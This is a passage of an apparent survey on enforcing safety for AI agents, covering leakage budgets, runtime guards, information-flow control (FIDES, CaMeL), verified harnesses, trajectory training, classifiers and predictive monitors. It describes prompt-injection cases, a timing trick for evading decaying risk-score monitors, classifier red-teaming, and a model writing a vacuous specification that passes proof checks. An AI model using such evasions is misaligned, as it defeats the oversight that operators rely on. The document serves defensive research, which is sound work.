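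In the preprint of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) give figures for a smaller set of questions. With Mistral 7B as the small model, average leakage on 35 biology questions was 0.95 for the divided questions and 0.43 for the standard method. If the logarithms are natural, a model that started from a 25% guess would get these scores by reaching about 81% and 55%. On 64 chemistry questions, average leakage was 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models in both versions are now old. Experts did not consider the individual questions explicitly dangerous, and picking the right option from a list is much easier than carrying out a procedure.

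The preprint also describes a defence that meets the limit. It returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. This multiplies the average usefulness of the replies by t. Suppose the worst answer could leak 2.0 and the total over 100 questions must stay below 1. Even if the dependence term is zero, each answer may leak only 0.01, so t is 0.01/2.0, or 0.5%. On average, the user would get an answer to only one question in 200, even if every question were harmless.

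The published version proves a limit that applies to every defence, including cleverer ones that could do better. If the answer to a legitimate question follows from the harmful knowledge, the legitimate user can learn little more than ε, apart from information that points away from the harmful answer. This limit affects, for example, a toxicologist who needs to know the same lethal dose as a poisoner.

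### Whether dangerous knowledge can have a budget

Differential privacy is designed to protect information about individuals while still letting people learn general facts. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premium rises. By their definition, the study has not leaked the smoker's information, because it would have reached the same conclusion without that person's record. Dangerous knowledge, such as how a toxin works, consists of general facts, so noise that hides one patient among thousands does not hide it. Noise strong enough to hide it would make the answer wrong for everyone.

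Much of this knowledge is also public already, so a budget should count only what an answer adds, which depends on the reader. Glukhov and colleagues' measure grows without limit as the reader's starting probability, p₀, approaches zero. A rise from 0.01% to 90% scores about 8.2, four times as much as a rise from 10% to 90%. The worst case therefore depends on which starting beliefs the developer lists, whereas differential privacy needs no such list.

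In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) studied a related task. A system had to review a set of items and identify those whose release, combined with a larger body of widely known information, would make a protected fact easier to infer. Existing techniques gave some protection, but systems that were better at inferring facts were not necessarily better at preventing inference, so a more capable model may not be better at keeping track of what is safe to release.

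Budgets are also hard to apply across many users. If each user has a separate budget, people can pool their answers or open new accounts. If everyone shares one, ordinary use exhausts it. For example, if a typical borderline question leaks 0.001 and the shared limit is 1, a service with a million users would reach the limit once one user in a thousand had asked one such question. The service could count each fact against the shared budget only once, since repeating an answer gives nothing new to people who pool what they have. But the budget would never refill, because a fact about a toxin stays known once it is out, whereas a hospital gets new patients whose records nobody has asked about yet.

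There is also no agreed unit of harm. Two answers can raise someone's confidence by the same amount even if one covers a detail that any competent person could work out and the other covers the step at which most attempts fail. Even in differential privacy, where ε has an exact meaning, *Composition of Differential Privacy* notes that the designer must make a value judgement about which parts of a system deserve more of the privacy budget. For dangerous knowledge, the designer would have to consider how much harm each fact makes possible, and experts could reasonably disagree about that by large factors.

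A leakage budget for everything dangerous that a public chatbot knows is therefore not workable at present. A budget is much more likely to work when the secret is specific and somebody owns it. In Pandey and colleagues' study, a guard applied such a budget by keeping a running total of shared calendar information. It worked because the user had consented to a definite amount and every disclosure passed through one place. A company could do the same for a customer database, and could give the agent only differentially private statistics if the agent doesn't need individual records. For dangerous knowledge, Glukhov and colleagues' measure is more useful as a test score than as a budget, because researchers can use it to compare how much different models or filters give away over a series of harmless-looking questions.

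## Rules enforced on the agent's actions by software outside the model

The running total of calendar disclosures worked because ordinary software kept the count and could block a disclosure whatever the model did. Such software can be designed to satisfy three of the proposition's premises. It can store the relevant history (premise 1), stand between the agent and every effect that matters (premise 4), and make refusal safe (premise 5).

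### What a guard can enforce by watching one run

Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a guard can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps as they happen and stop the program before the next one. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. A safety property here is one whose every violation has a bad prefix.

The proof follows from three limits on the guard. It observes only one run, so the policy must be true or false of each run on its own. It cannot observe future steps, so it cannot let an unacceptable run continue on the chance that a later step will repair it. It can stop a run only after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable by some finite point.

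A guard still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it must also be able to stop whatever would complete the violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A guard cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, stopping the program is enough. Similarly, if the company wants the temporary copy of the password file gone by five o'clock, stopping the agent at four leaves the copy on the shared drive. If the deadline is step 20 instead, stopping the agent at step 19 satisfies the rule, but the copy is still there.

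Guards that can only stop a run are easy to combine. A run continues only if every guard allows it, so together the guards enforce all their policies. A company can add a spending limit to an agent without proving again that its email rule works.

### A guard for the password example

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. A small change turns this into the property Φ from the password example, extended here to every confidential file, so that the agent sends no email outside the company after reading one. The guard stores one bit, r, which starts at 0 and stays at 1 once set.

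| Proposed call | If r = 0 | If r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a confidential file | set r to 1, then run the call | run the call |
| Send an email outside the company | run the call | block the call |
| Anything else | run the call | run the call |

The proof that this guard enforces Φ uses an invariant, which is a condition on the system's state that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Here the invariant has two parts:

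- (a) if the agent has read a confidential file, then r = 1;
- (b) no outside email has followed such a read.

The proof takes three steps.

1. *The invariant holds at the start.* The agent has read nothing and sent nothing, so both parts are true.
2. *Every permitted action preserves it.* Reading a confidential file leaves r at 1 and sends no email, so both parts still hold. An outside email runs only if r = 0. By part (a), the agent has then read no confidential file, so the email does not follow such a read, and (b) still holds. The email also leaves (a) unaffected. Any other call changes neither r nor the facts in (a) and (b), and a blocked call changes nothing.
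3. *The invariant implies the property.* Part (b) holds after every step, so no run ever contains a bad prefix, and Φ holds.

The proof fails without part (a). If the agent had read a file and r was still 0, part (b) would be true, but the guard would allow the next outside email. For the same reason, the guard sets r before it runs the read. If it set r afterwards, an email sent during the read could get through.

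The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its calls, so it holds for any model, including one that an attacker controls. It does assume that the guard classifies files and addresses correctly, that the agent cannot change r, and that no other route leads to a file or to the outside. Schneider warns that some of the routes by which a program can send messages may be hard to find, and that the rule has to cover all of them. An office agent might send data out in a calendar invitation, a shared document or the address of a web page it fetches, so each of these must be treated as an outside email. The bit must also cover every session and helper agent that shares files or memory, or the agent could read the password in one session and send it in another.

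### Components that depend on one another

The guard relies on the file system to mark confidential files correctly. The file system may rely on the guard to keep the agent from altering those marks. It is not obvious that two guarantees can support each other this way. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows when they can, using two tiny programs that run side by side. One repeatedly sets a variable c to the current value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Both variables start at 0.

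In Abadi and Lamport's example, the first program guarantees that c is always 0 as long as d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both variables at 0. If "eventually 1" replaces "always 0" in both guarantees, each is still true on its own, since c will eventually be 1 if d stays at 1 long enough for the first program to copy it. But the two programs together still leave both variables at 0 forever.

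If "always 0" fails, it fails at a particular moment. Whichever program failed first would do so while the other's guarantee still held, and its own guarantee rules that out. So neither program can be the first to fail, by the same induction as in the proof of the proposition. This argument doesn't work for "eventually 1", because it fails at no particular moment and so there is no first failure to rule out. Circular reasoning of this kind, called assume-guarantee reasoning, is straightforward for safety properties but can go wrong for others.

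Abadi and Lamport also require a component's guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption about its surroundings. They added this requirement because their earlier form, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", lets a component break its guarantee first, provided that its surroundings break the assumption later. For example, a guard that let the agent alter a mark would still meet its specification if the file system then reported the wrong mark.

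To include a language model as a component, a developer would have to guarantee that its next action is acceptable after every history in which the other components have met their guarantees. This requirement is premise 3 applied to fewer histories, because the other components can block some inputs to the model. But developers can only estimate how often a model fails, and after its first failure the other components' guarantees may no longer hold, because they depend on the model not failing. It is safer to assume nothing about the model and prove guarantees about the ordinary software around it.

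### Labels that follow the data

Under the one-bit guard, an agent that has read a confidential file cannot send even a lunch invitation to anyone outside the company. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data. One kind of label lists who may read the data. Suppose Ann and Ben may read the minutes of a meeting, and Ben and Carla may read a budget. Only Ben may read both, so the guard lets the agent send a summary of the two documents only to him. A second kind of label records whether the data came from a trusted source.

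*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses both kinds. In one example, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward a private message to a stranger. The email has an untrusted label, and while it is in the model's input, the guard blocks consequential actions such as sending email to an outside address. The guard therefore does not need to recognise the instruction.

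Applied strictly, this rule would stop most work as soon as the agent opened its inbox. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, which the model can pass to a tool by name without reading their contents. If the task depends on the content of a text, a second model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, which limits the effect of any injected instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injected instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic design when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used o1, though both models are now old.

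Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates instructions from data more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, again without tools, extracts values such as names and addresses from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a rule before each tool call. An injected instruction can change a value but cannot add a step to the program. If it changes a payment's recipient, a rule requiring recipients to come from a trusted source blocks the call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

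More recent results show that this protection can make an agent less useful. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 others, the plan did not do what the user had asked. Most of the remaining 26 failed because CaMeL's rules blocked a harmless task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) argues that this loss of usefulness is likely to shrink as models get better at planning. Better planning should help with the 22 failed plans, but not with tasks that the rules forbid outright.

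Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data are. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not data-independent, because the agent has to read the list to find out what to do. An agent can solve tasks like this only if its designers let some information from the data influence its choices, and an attacker may have written that data.

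These labels also cover only data that the agent copies or computes with, so they don't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions, as when the scheduling assistant revealed an interview by offering a different slot.

CaMeL checks its rules against one tool call at a time, so the rules cannot easily express requirements about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which adds a check of the complete plan before any of it runs. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite diagram of states, and a program called a model checker searches every path through the diagram for violations. If it finds one, the planning model receives the offending path and tries again. In a scenario about responding to computer intrusions, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

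This result was expected, because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express. Four of the six violations that CaMeL missed concerned the order of actions, such as cutting a computer off from the network without approval. A guard with a little memory, like the one-bit guard, could enforce those rules too. The other two broke rules that require something to happen eventually, for example that someone must resolve every incident ticket or pass it on. No guard that only watches and stops a run can enforce these. CaMeLoT can check them because it has the whole plan in advance, which Schneider's guards do not. CaMeLoT treats uncertain data as untrusted and allows for any number of loop repetitions, so it may reject some safe plans.

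### Proofs about a model that may do anything

The invariant proof for the one-bit guard covered a three-row table. Real agent software has far more code, and a mistake in it could defeat the guard. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the code that connects a model to its tools. They represent the model as a function with no body, which may return any action the interface allows. A proof must show that the code produces only permitted effects, whichever action the model returns. The proof does not depend on the model's training, intelligence or intentions, so a more capable model cannot invalidate it.

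The proof compares two descriptions of the system. The abstract one specifies safe behaviour, and the concrete one follows the code. The two must start in matching states, and every step of the concrete system must match a step of the abstract one. Whenever the abstract step is safe, the concrete step must be safe too. By induction, the code is then safe for every possible sequence of actions.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with an interface of four action types. They proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace, can use only tools on an approved list, and cannot exceed a set number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

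The theorem assumes, without proving, premise 4, which says that every effect open to the agent must pass through the verified interface. A direct call to the operating system or a flaw in the hardware therefore lies outside the proof. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified code inside a conventional sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from such gaps. They also stress that the interface must be narrow, because a proof that the agent uses only approved tools guarantees very little if one of those tools runs arbitrary shell commands.

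A proof can also succeed because its specification requires nothing. Moon and Varshney tried their method on a second program, whose main effects had no counterpart in the policy template. When the model writing the safety condition could read the program's code, it left the corresponding field of the template empty. The condition then applied to no events, so it was trivially true, and it passed Dafny and three further checks meant to catch poor specifications. When the model could not read the code, it used the field to represent a similar effect, and the condition was not trivially true.

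### A proof with every call

Whoever writes a fixed policy has to work out in advance, for every situation, which actions could lead to harm. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) give part of that work to the agent. The parties to a contract state what must remain true, and with each tool call the agent has to submit a formal proof that the call will keep it true. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof may be hard but checking one is easy, so the difficult work falls to the agent, which nobody has to trust.

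In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The hotel is then rated 5, below the minimum. The agent finds another hotel rated 8 and books it for €900. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and that call fails too. In both cases, the Airlock finds only that the proof is invalid and doesn't detect the commission or the deception.

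This leaves the agent free to plan. The contract sets no limit on single payments, so after spending €900 the agent could commit the remaining €1,100 to one booking or several. The contract can also reward completion, with the Airlock holding €300 for the agency until the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout for every agent, including a malicious one, and have formalised their results in the proof assistant Lean.

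The family still has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software, the formal descriptions of what each tool does, and the ratings. No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties agree on a particular model and prompt to rate hotels, and the contract treats the resulting rating as the truth. The proof guarantees that the hotel has a rating of at least 7, but misleading photos or reviews may raise that rating. Writing a contract that matches what the parties intend is also hard, although Ciliberto and colleagues expect people to reuse reviewed templates for common tasks.

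### What a guard has to see and remember

Many agents now run unsupervised in a loop. They pick up a job, carry it out, store notes and move on to the next one. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that most guards reset with each job, while the agent's notes and the effects of its actions carry over. They derive two requirements for guards that can handle this carryover.

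The first concerns what the guard receives. If everything it receives over a whole series of jobs has the same probability distribution during an attack as during harmless work, the guard will raise the alarm equally often in both cases, as with the two shares of a secret bit. Wu and colleagues' version of the argument covers entire series and does not assume that the jobs are independent. Storing more of the same material does not help, because the guard needs evidence that differs between the two cases, such as who authorised an action, where a job came from or whether someone has already rejected it.

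The second requirement concerns memory. Some guards keep a risk score that rises after a suspicious event and fades during quiet periods. If the event raises the score to ρ, the guard blocks risky actions while the score is at least θ, and each quiet job multiplies the score by γ, then the guard allows risky actions again after

k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

jobs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score is 0.56 after one job and about 0.39 after two, so k is 2. An attacker has to wait only this long, however many jobs the series contains. In an experiment with these values, no attack succeeded after one quiet job, but 97% succeeded after two. Wu and colleagues' own system, LoopHarness, stops the score from fading once the agent or its surroundings have broken one of certain definite rules, such as a rule against forged records of origin. With that change,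 no attack in the experiment succeeded after one, two or four quiet jobs.

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments, over a series of any length. They make three assumptions:

- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and at most m can occur in each round of the loop.
- If an unauthorised action satisfies the written rules, a separate check flags that round with probability at least δ, whatever has happened before, and a flag stops the loop.
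- No restart or restored backup can lower the count of rule-breaking actions. The loop stops when this count reaches B.

The expected number of unauthorised actions is then at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ.

The term B + m − 1 covers actions that break the written rules. The count can be at most B − 1 when the loop last passes a check, and at most m more actions can follow before the next check. The term m/δ covers actions that satisfy the written rules but that the operator would not want. On average, at most 1/δ rounds with such actions can occur up to and including the first flag, and each contains at most m of them. With the invented values B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 4 + 4 = 8.

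Unlike a sum of failure rates per turn, this limit does not grow with task length, because the system stops after a certain amount of trouble. But eight unauthorised payments may be far too many. The first part of the limit holds even if the checking model helps the attacker, since it depends only on recorded facts. The second part depends on δ, which must hold for every possible history, something no finite test can establish. In tests with attackers who adapted to the defence, it stopped as few as 51% of attempts, or 39% when the same model acted as agent and checker. Wu and colleagues caution that these figures are not estimates of δ.

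In the main experiment, 0.1% of 1,000 attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4 to 97.6% against five other configurations. LoopHarness also completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks. Each type of attack broke a rule that LoopHarness checks, so the result shows that the software enforces its rules but is weaker evidence of how it handles attacks its designers did not foresee. The difference was smaller on held-out tasks where a single job contained some evidence of the attack. Over 20 jobs, 6.2% of attacks succeeded against a guard that started afresh each time, and none succeeded against LoopHarness. The experiments used one set of models and one run of each test.

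The permanent memory creates a new weakness. When an attacker tried only to trigger the lasting restriction, LoopHarness never finished all the jobs in a series, while the guard that started afresh finished them all in every series. LoopHarness has no safe way to lift the restriction. Wu and colleagues recommend having an authorised person clear the specific restriction, which requires someone to be available when the agent stops.

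### Programs that nobody can approve in advance

Agents also write programs, and approving a program once cannot always replace watching it run. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that, for a rule such as "never open the safe", no rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. The theorem concerns rulebooks that back every verdict with evidence a machine can check in finite time. Such a rulebook can reject every unsafe program, because the evidence is the number of steps after which the program opens the safe.

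For example, a program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It complies if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved. Rules that published output must not depend on a secret, or that every request must eventually get an answer, are harder still, because no rulebook can cover either all the compliant programs or all the violating ones.

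With a time limit, a checker can answer the question by running the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some programs. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict about that program reached well before the limit is wrong.

These results do not affect a guard that blocks the forbidden action when the program attempts it, because such a guard needs no verdict in advance. A company can also reject some safe programs, as long as the set it approves is checkable and includes every program it must run and no unsafe ones. The verifier for Linux kernel extensions works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe and rejecting some safe ones. Hard cases also seem to be rare unless someone creates them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found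 that 1.6% were unsafe, and a test run of 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. These figures may not apply to an agent trying to get past the checker, because it would not write programs at random.

### Harm in free text

All these systems work best when harm depends on which tool the agent calls and with what data. They do much less for a chatbot whose only action is to reply, because every reply is the same kind of action and whether it is harmful depends on its meaning. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason. An agent allowed to email customers can also lie to them without breaking any rule about recipients.

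Labels can protect a password without anyone interpreting the text, because they record that the data came from a confidential file. This does not work for dangerous knowledge that a model acquired in training, because the model does not fetch it from a labelled source. A developer can add a classifier that reads each reply, but the classifier is a model with its own error rate, so the safety of the conversation again depends on premise 3.

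### Tasks that are unsafe to stop halfway

A guard that can only block actions satisfies premise 5 if doing nothing is always acceptable. Suppose an agent moves money by withdrawing it from one account and then paying it into another. If a guard blocks the second step, the money is in neither account. Banks avoid this by treating the transfer as a single transaction, which either happens completely or has no effect. An agent's designer can do the same by offering one "transfer" tool instead of two tools, so the guard allows or blocks the whole transfer before any money moves.

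Some tasks need a guard that can take actions as well as block them. Such a guard can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, and the Airlock does something similar when it refunds the family at the deadline. For the temporary copy of the password file, the guard could block the copy's creation until ordinary software has scheduled its deletion. The invariant would be that every copy has a scheduled deletion, so stopping the agent would no longer leave a file behind, provided the scheduler works.

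This approach requires the designer to know a safe way to finish or undo each step. Undoing a step can be as simple as deleting a file, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has read. If an agent is halfway through repairing a hospital's network, stopping and continuing may both be unsafe, and the guard has no rule for this case unless someone has worked one out beforehand.

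## Training and monitoring on whole trajectories

Nobody can write a rule for every situation an agent may meet, and rules about tool calls do little against harm in free text. Developers therefore also train models and guards on examples, hoping they will learn to judge new histories correctly and so satisfy premise 3 of the proposition. Training on isolated replies leaves out most of the histories that arise in use, so researchers have recently trained and monitored on whole trajectories.

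### Rewarding a trajectory

A per-reply reward grades one reply after a given history. A trajectory-level reward grades everything the agent did during a task, including tool calls that its closing message doesn't mention. *ToolHazard* (2026), which trains agents to resist injected instructions, uses the reward

R(τ) = R_task(τ) − R_injected(τ).

The first term measures whether the agent completed the user's task, and the second whether it obeyed an instruction that an attacker had planted.

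Suppose each term is 0 or 1. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and so does one that completes the task but leaks the password. If an agent always completes the task but obeys the attacker with probability p, attempting the task earns 1 − p on average and refusing earns 0, so attempting is the better choice unless the agent is certain to be hijacked. Multiplying the penalty by c changes the average to 1 − cp, so refusing becomes better once p exceeds 1/c, or 5% when c = 20. By choosing c, the developer decides how much useful work the agent should give up to avoid one leak.

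A single grade also doesn't show which step was at fault. ToolHazard's training method, GRPO, runs the same task several times. It makes every step of an above-average run more likely and every step of a below-average run less likely. If the model read the password file at step 3 and emailed the password at step 12, GRPO discourages every step of that run equally, including the harmless ones. Over many runs, it discourages mainly the email, because successful runs also read the file. But rare failures provide little to learn from. If one run in 1,000 leaks and GRPO compares eight runs at a time, more than 99% of the comparisons contain no leak.

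A developer can find the fault faster by restarting the task from each step and comparing the outcomes, but ten restarts from each of 20 steps take 200 extra runs. If a program can evaluate the safety property Φ, the developer can instead blame the action that completed the bad prefix, but an earlier step may have made the violation unavoidable. For example, an agent that copies the password file to a drive where it cannot delete anything makes its mistake then, although the violation isn't complete until the deadline for deleting the copy passes.

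### Practice on the model's own trajectories

It also matters whose trajectories the model learns from. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, whose bounds describe how errors grow in imitation learning, proposed a training procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on recordings of the teacher.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those situations.
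4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and return to step 2.

The learner now gets examples of what to do after its own mistakes, so its error rate ε is measured on the situations it actually reaches. Over T steps, the bound on the expected number of extra bad steps is then uεT instead of εT², where u is the most that one wrong step can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. With ε = 0.1%, T = 100 and u = 1, the bound falls from 10 to 0.1.

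This guarantee applies to the best learner that the rounds produce, and only in the environment where it was trained. For a language model, the environment includes the users, so someone who starts looking for weaknesses after training can lead the model into histories that no round covered. The procedure also needs a teacher that knows the right action in the middle of a trajectory that has already gone wrong.

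*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) argues for training agents the same way. Most existing supervision covers single responses or trajectories that the agent did not produce itself, and combining several goals into one sparse reward often teaches the agent to refuse too much. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes FATE, a method that turns an agent's own failures into examples of how to fix them. It chooses among repairs based on security, usefulness, needless refusal and whether the trajectory is valid, so a repair cannot be chosen just for refusing everything.

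### Results of multi-turn safety training

One of the larger reported improvements in multi-turn safety comes from training that contains no conversations. Li and colleagues, who proved that the training loss alone does not bound the risk of a trajectory, designed TRACE to make better use of 400 single-turn examples. It addresses the problem of credit within a reply. For each word j of a model refusal, let rⱼ be the logarithm of how much likelier the word is under the original model than under a copy stripped of its tendency to refuse. The credit for the word is

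Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the credit after the last word is 0. Suppose "I", "cannot" and "help" have r values of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4, and λ is 0.5. Working backwards, their credits are 0.4 for "help", 2.2 for "cannot" and 1.3 for "I". The first word gets substantial credit because it leads into the refusal, although it reveals almost nothing by itself. TRACE converts these credits into limited weights for training. It also lowers the probability of selected words in harmful replies, along with likely alternatives to them.

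Li and colleagues tested five open-weights models on seven sets of multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to each trained model. With their method, the average attack success rate was 29.0%, compared with 51.9% for the best of seven other training methods for each model. The training data had no multi-turn examples, so all seven attack sets were new to the models. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the credit calculation raised the average from 27% to 50%. Several of the other methods made multi-turn safety worse, and on Qwen-3.6-27B all seven raised the attack success rate, from 47% before training to between 55% and 59%.

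TRACE also raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on a set of safe prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%. A milder setting reduced this to 12.2%, with attacks succeeding 31% of the time. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 1.23 points, so such tests would not have detected the extra refusals. The hardest set of attacks still succeeded 54% of the time on average.

Training for agents has moved in the same direction. According to *Beyond Task Completion*, AgentAlign trains on refusals of harmful tasks and complete examples of harmless ones, and another method teaches agents to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) rewards models at each turn for both safety and helpfulness. It first had to teach them to refuse with stock replies, and its results show signs of over-refusal.

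*AgentBoundary* (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on 2,787 families of matched tasks. No agent consistently combined a high completion rate on authorised work with reliable blocking of concealed harm. But an add-on that corrects the agent's reasoning raised completion in all ten configurations tested, and in eight of them the agent blocked harm at least as well as before. Agents can therefore recover at least some of the lost work without becoming less safe.

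### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A guard can be trained separately from the model it protects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's replies, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. This helps because some replies look harmless without the request. The classifier now has the history of that conversation, which premise 1 requires, but not the history of other conversations or accounts.

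Anthropic paid testers to look for ways to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries with the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 with the new one. The rate per query roughly halved, but the old rate would produce only about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries, so finding two could be luck. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 queries and 1,700 hours of testing, and nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in detail.

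The final system starts with a probe, a very cheap classifier that uses numbers the protected model has already computed. Training the probe raises the problem of blame again, since each label covers an entire exchange but the probe has to give a score at every word. Two replies may share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at word t by

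wₜ = e^(zₜ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ),

where zₜ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 words or word fragments, and higher means more harmful. A passage with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless without a significant penalty, while a confident false alarm costs it a great deal.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries but blocked none. The 2025 system had flagged 0.38%, but a rebuilt version of the old design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from reading the whole exchange. An average over all traffic also hides that some users are affected more than others. The 2025 classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related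 queries that the model itself had not refused.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

Other guards estimate whether a violation will happen later. Dhodapkar and Pishori built SafetyDrift around a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. SafetyDrift assigns an agent to one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They estimated the probabilities of moving between levels from 285 recorded runs.

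For example, an agent at the "mild" level has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to "elevated" and a 13% chance of committing a violation. From "elevated", the chance of a violation is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps from "mild" is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 24%.

Extending the calculation to five steps gives 46%. The monitor uses separate estimates for four types of task and intervenes when the predicted risk passes a threshold. The table compares this monitor with simpler ones on 72 further runs, 38 of which contained a violation.

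| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

On average, SafetyDrift raised the alarm 3.7 steps before the violation. But it computes its state from the same tool rules that define a violation, while the language models had to judge for themselves. The type of task also nearly determined the outcome. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run from the start would have caught 97% of violations and flagged 12% of safe runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that following the trajectory improves detection.

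*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Markov chain, but its states are combinations of facts chosen by an expert, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The guard intervenes when the predicted chance of remaining safe falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
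|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of remaining safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent early prevented most unsafe runs, mainly because the agent did little of the work. Warning the agent preserved more of the work because it could change its plan, for example by turning off the stove before leaving the kitchen. Stopping the agent after it has left would leave the stove on, so premise 5 fails in this case unless the guard acts early enough.

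In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios, while an older monitor, REDriver, gave none in three of them at its least strict setting. With a threshold of 30%, ProbGuard raised no false alarms, but some of its warnings came less than half a second before the violation. At 50%, it raised false alarms in 75% of safe scenarios, and at 70%, it did so in all of them.

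A theorem limits the error in ProbGuard's predicted probability if the chain has enough data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence needs at least 185 recorded runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. They used 30 per scenario or task, so the theorem does not cover the monitors they tested. Even with enough data, it would not cover errors caused by leaving something important out of the chosen facts.

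### Bringing scattered evidence together

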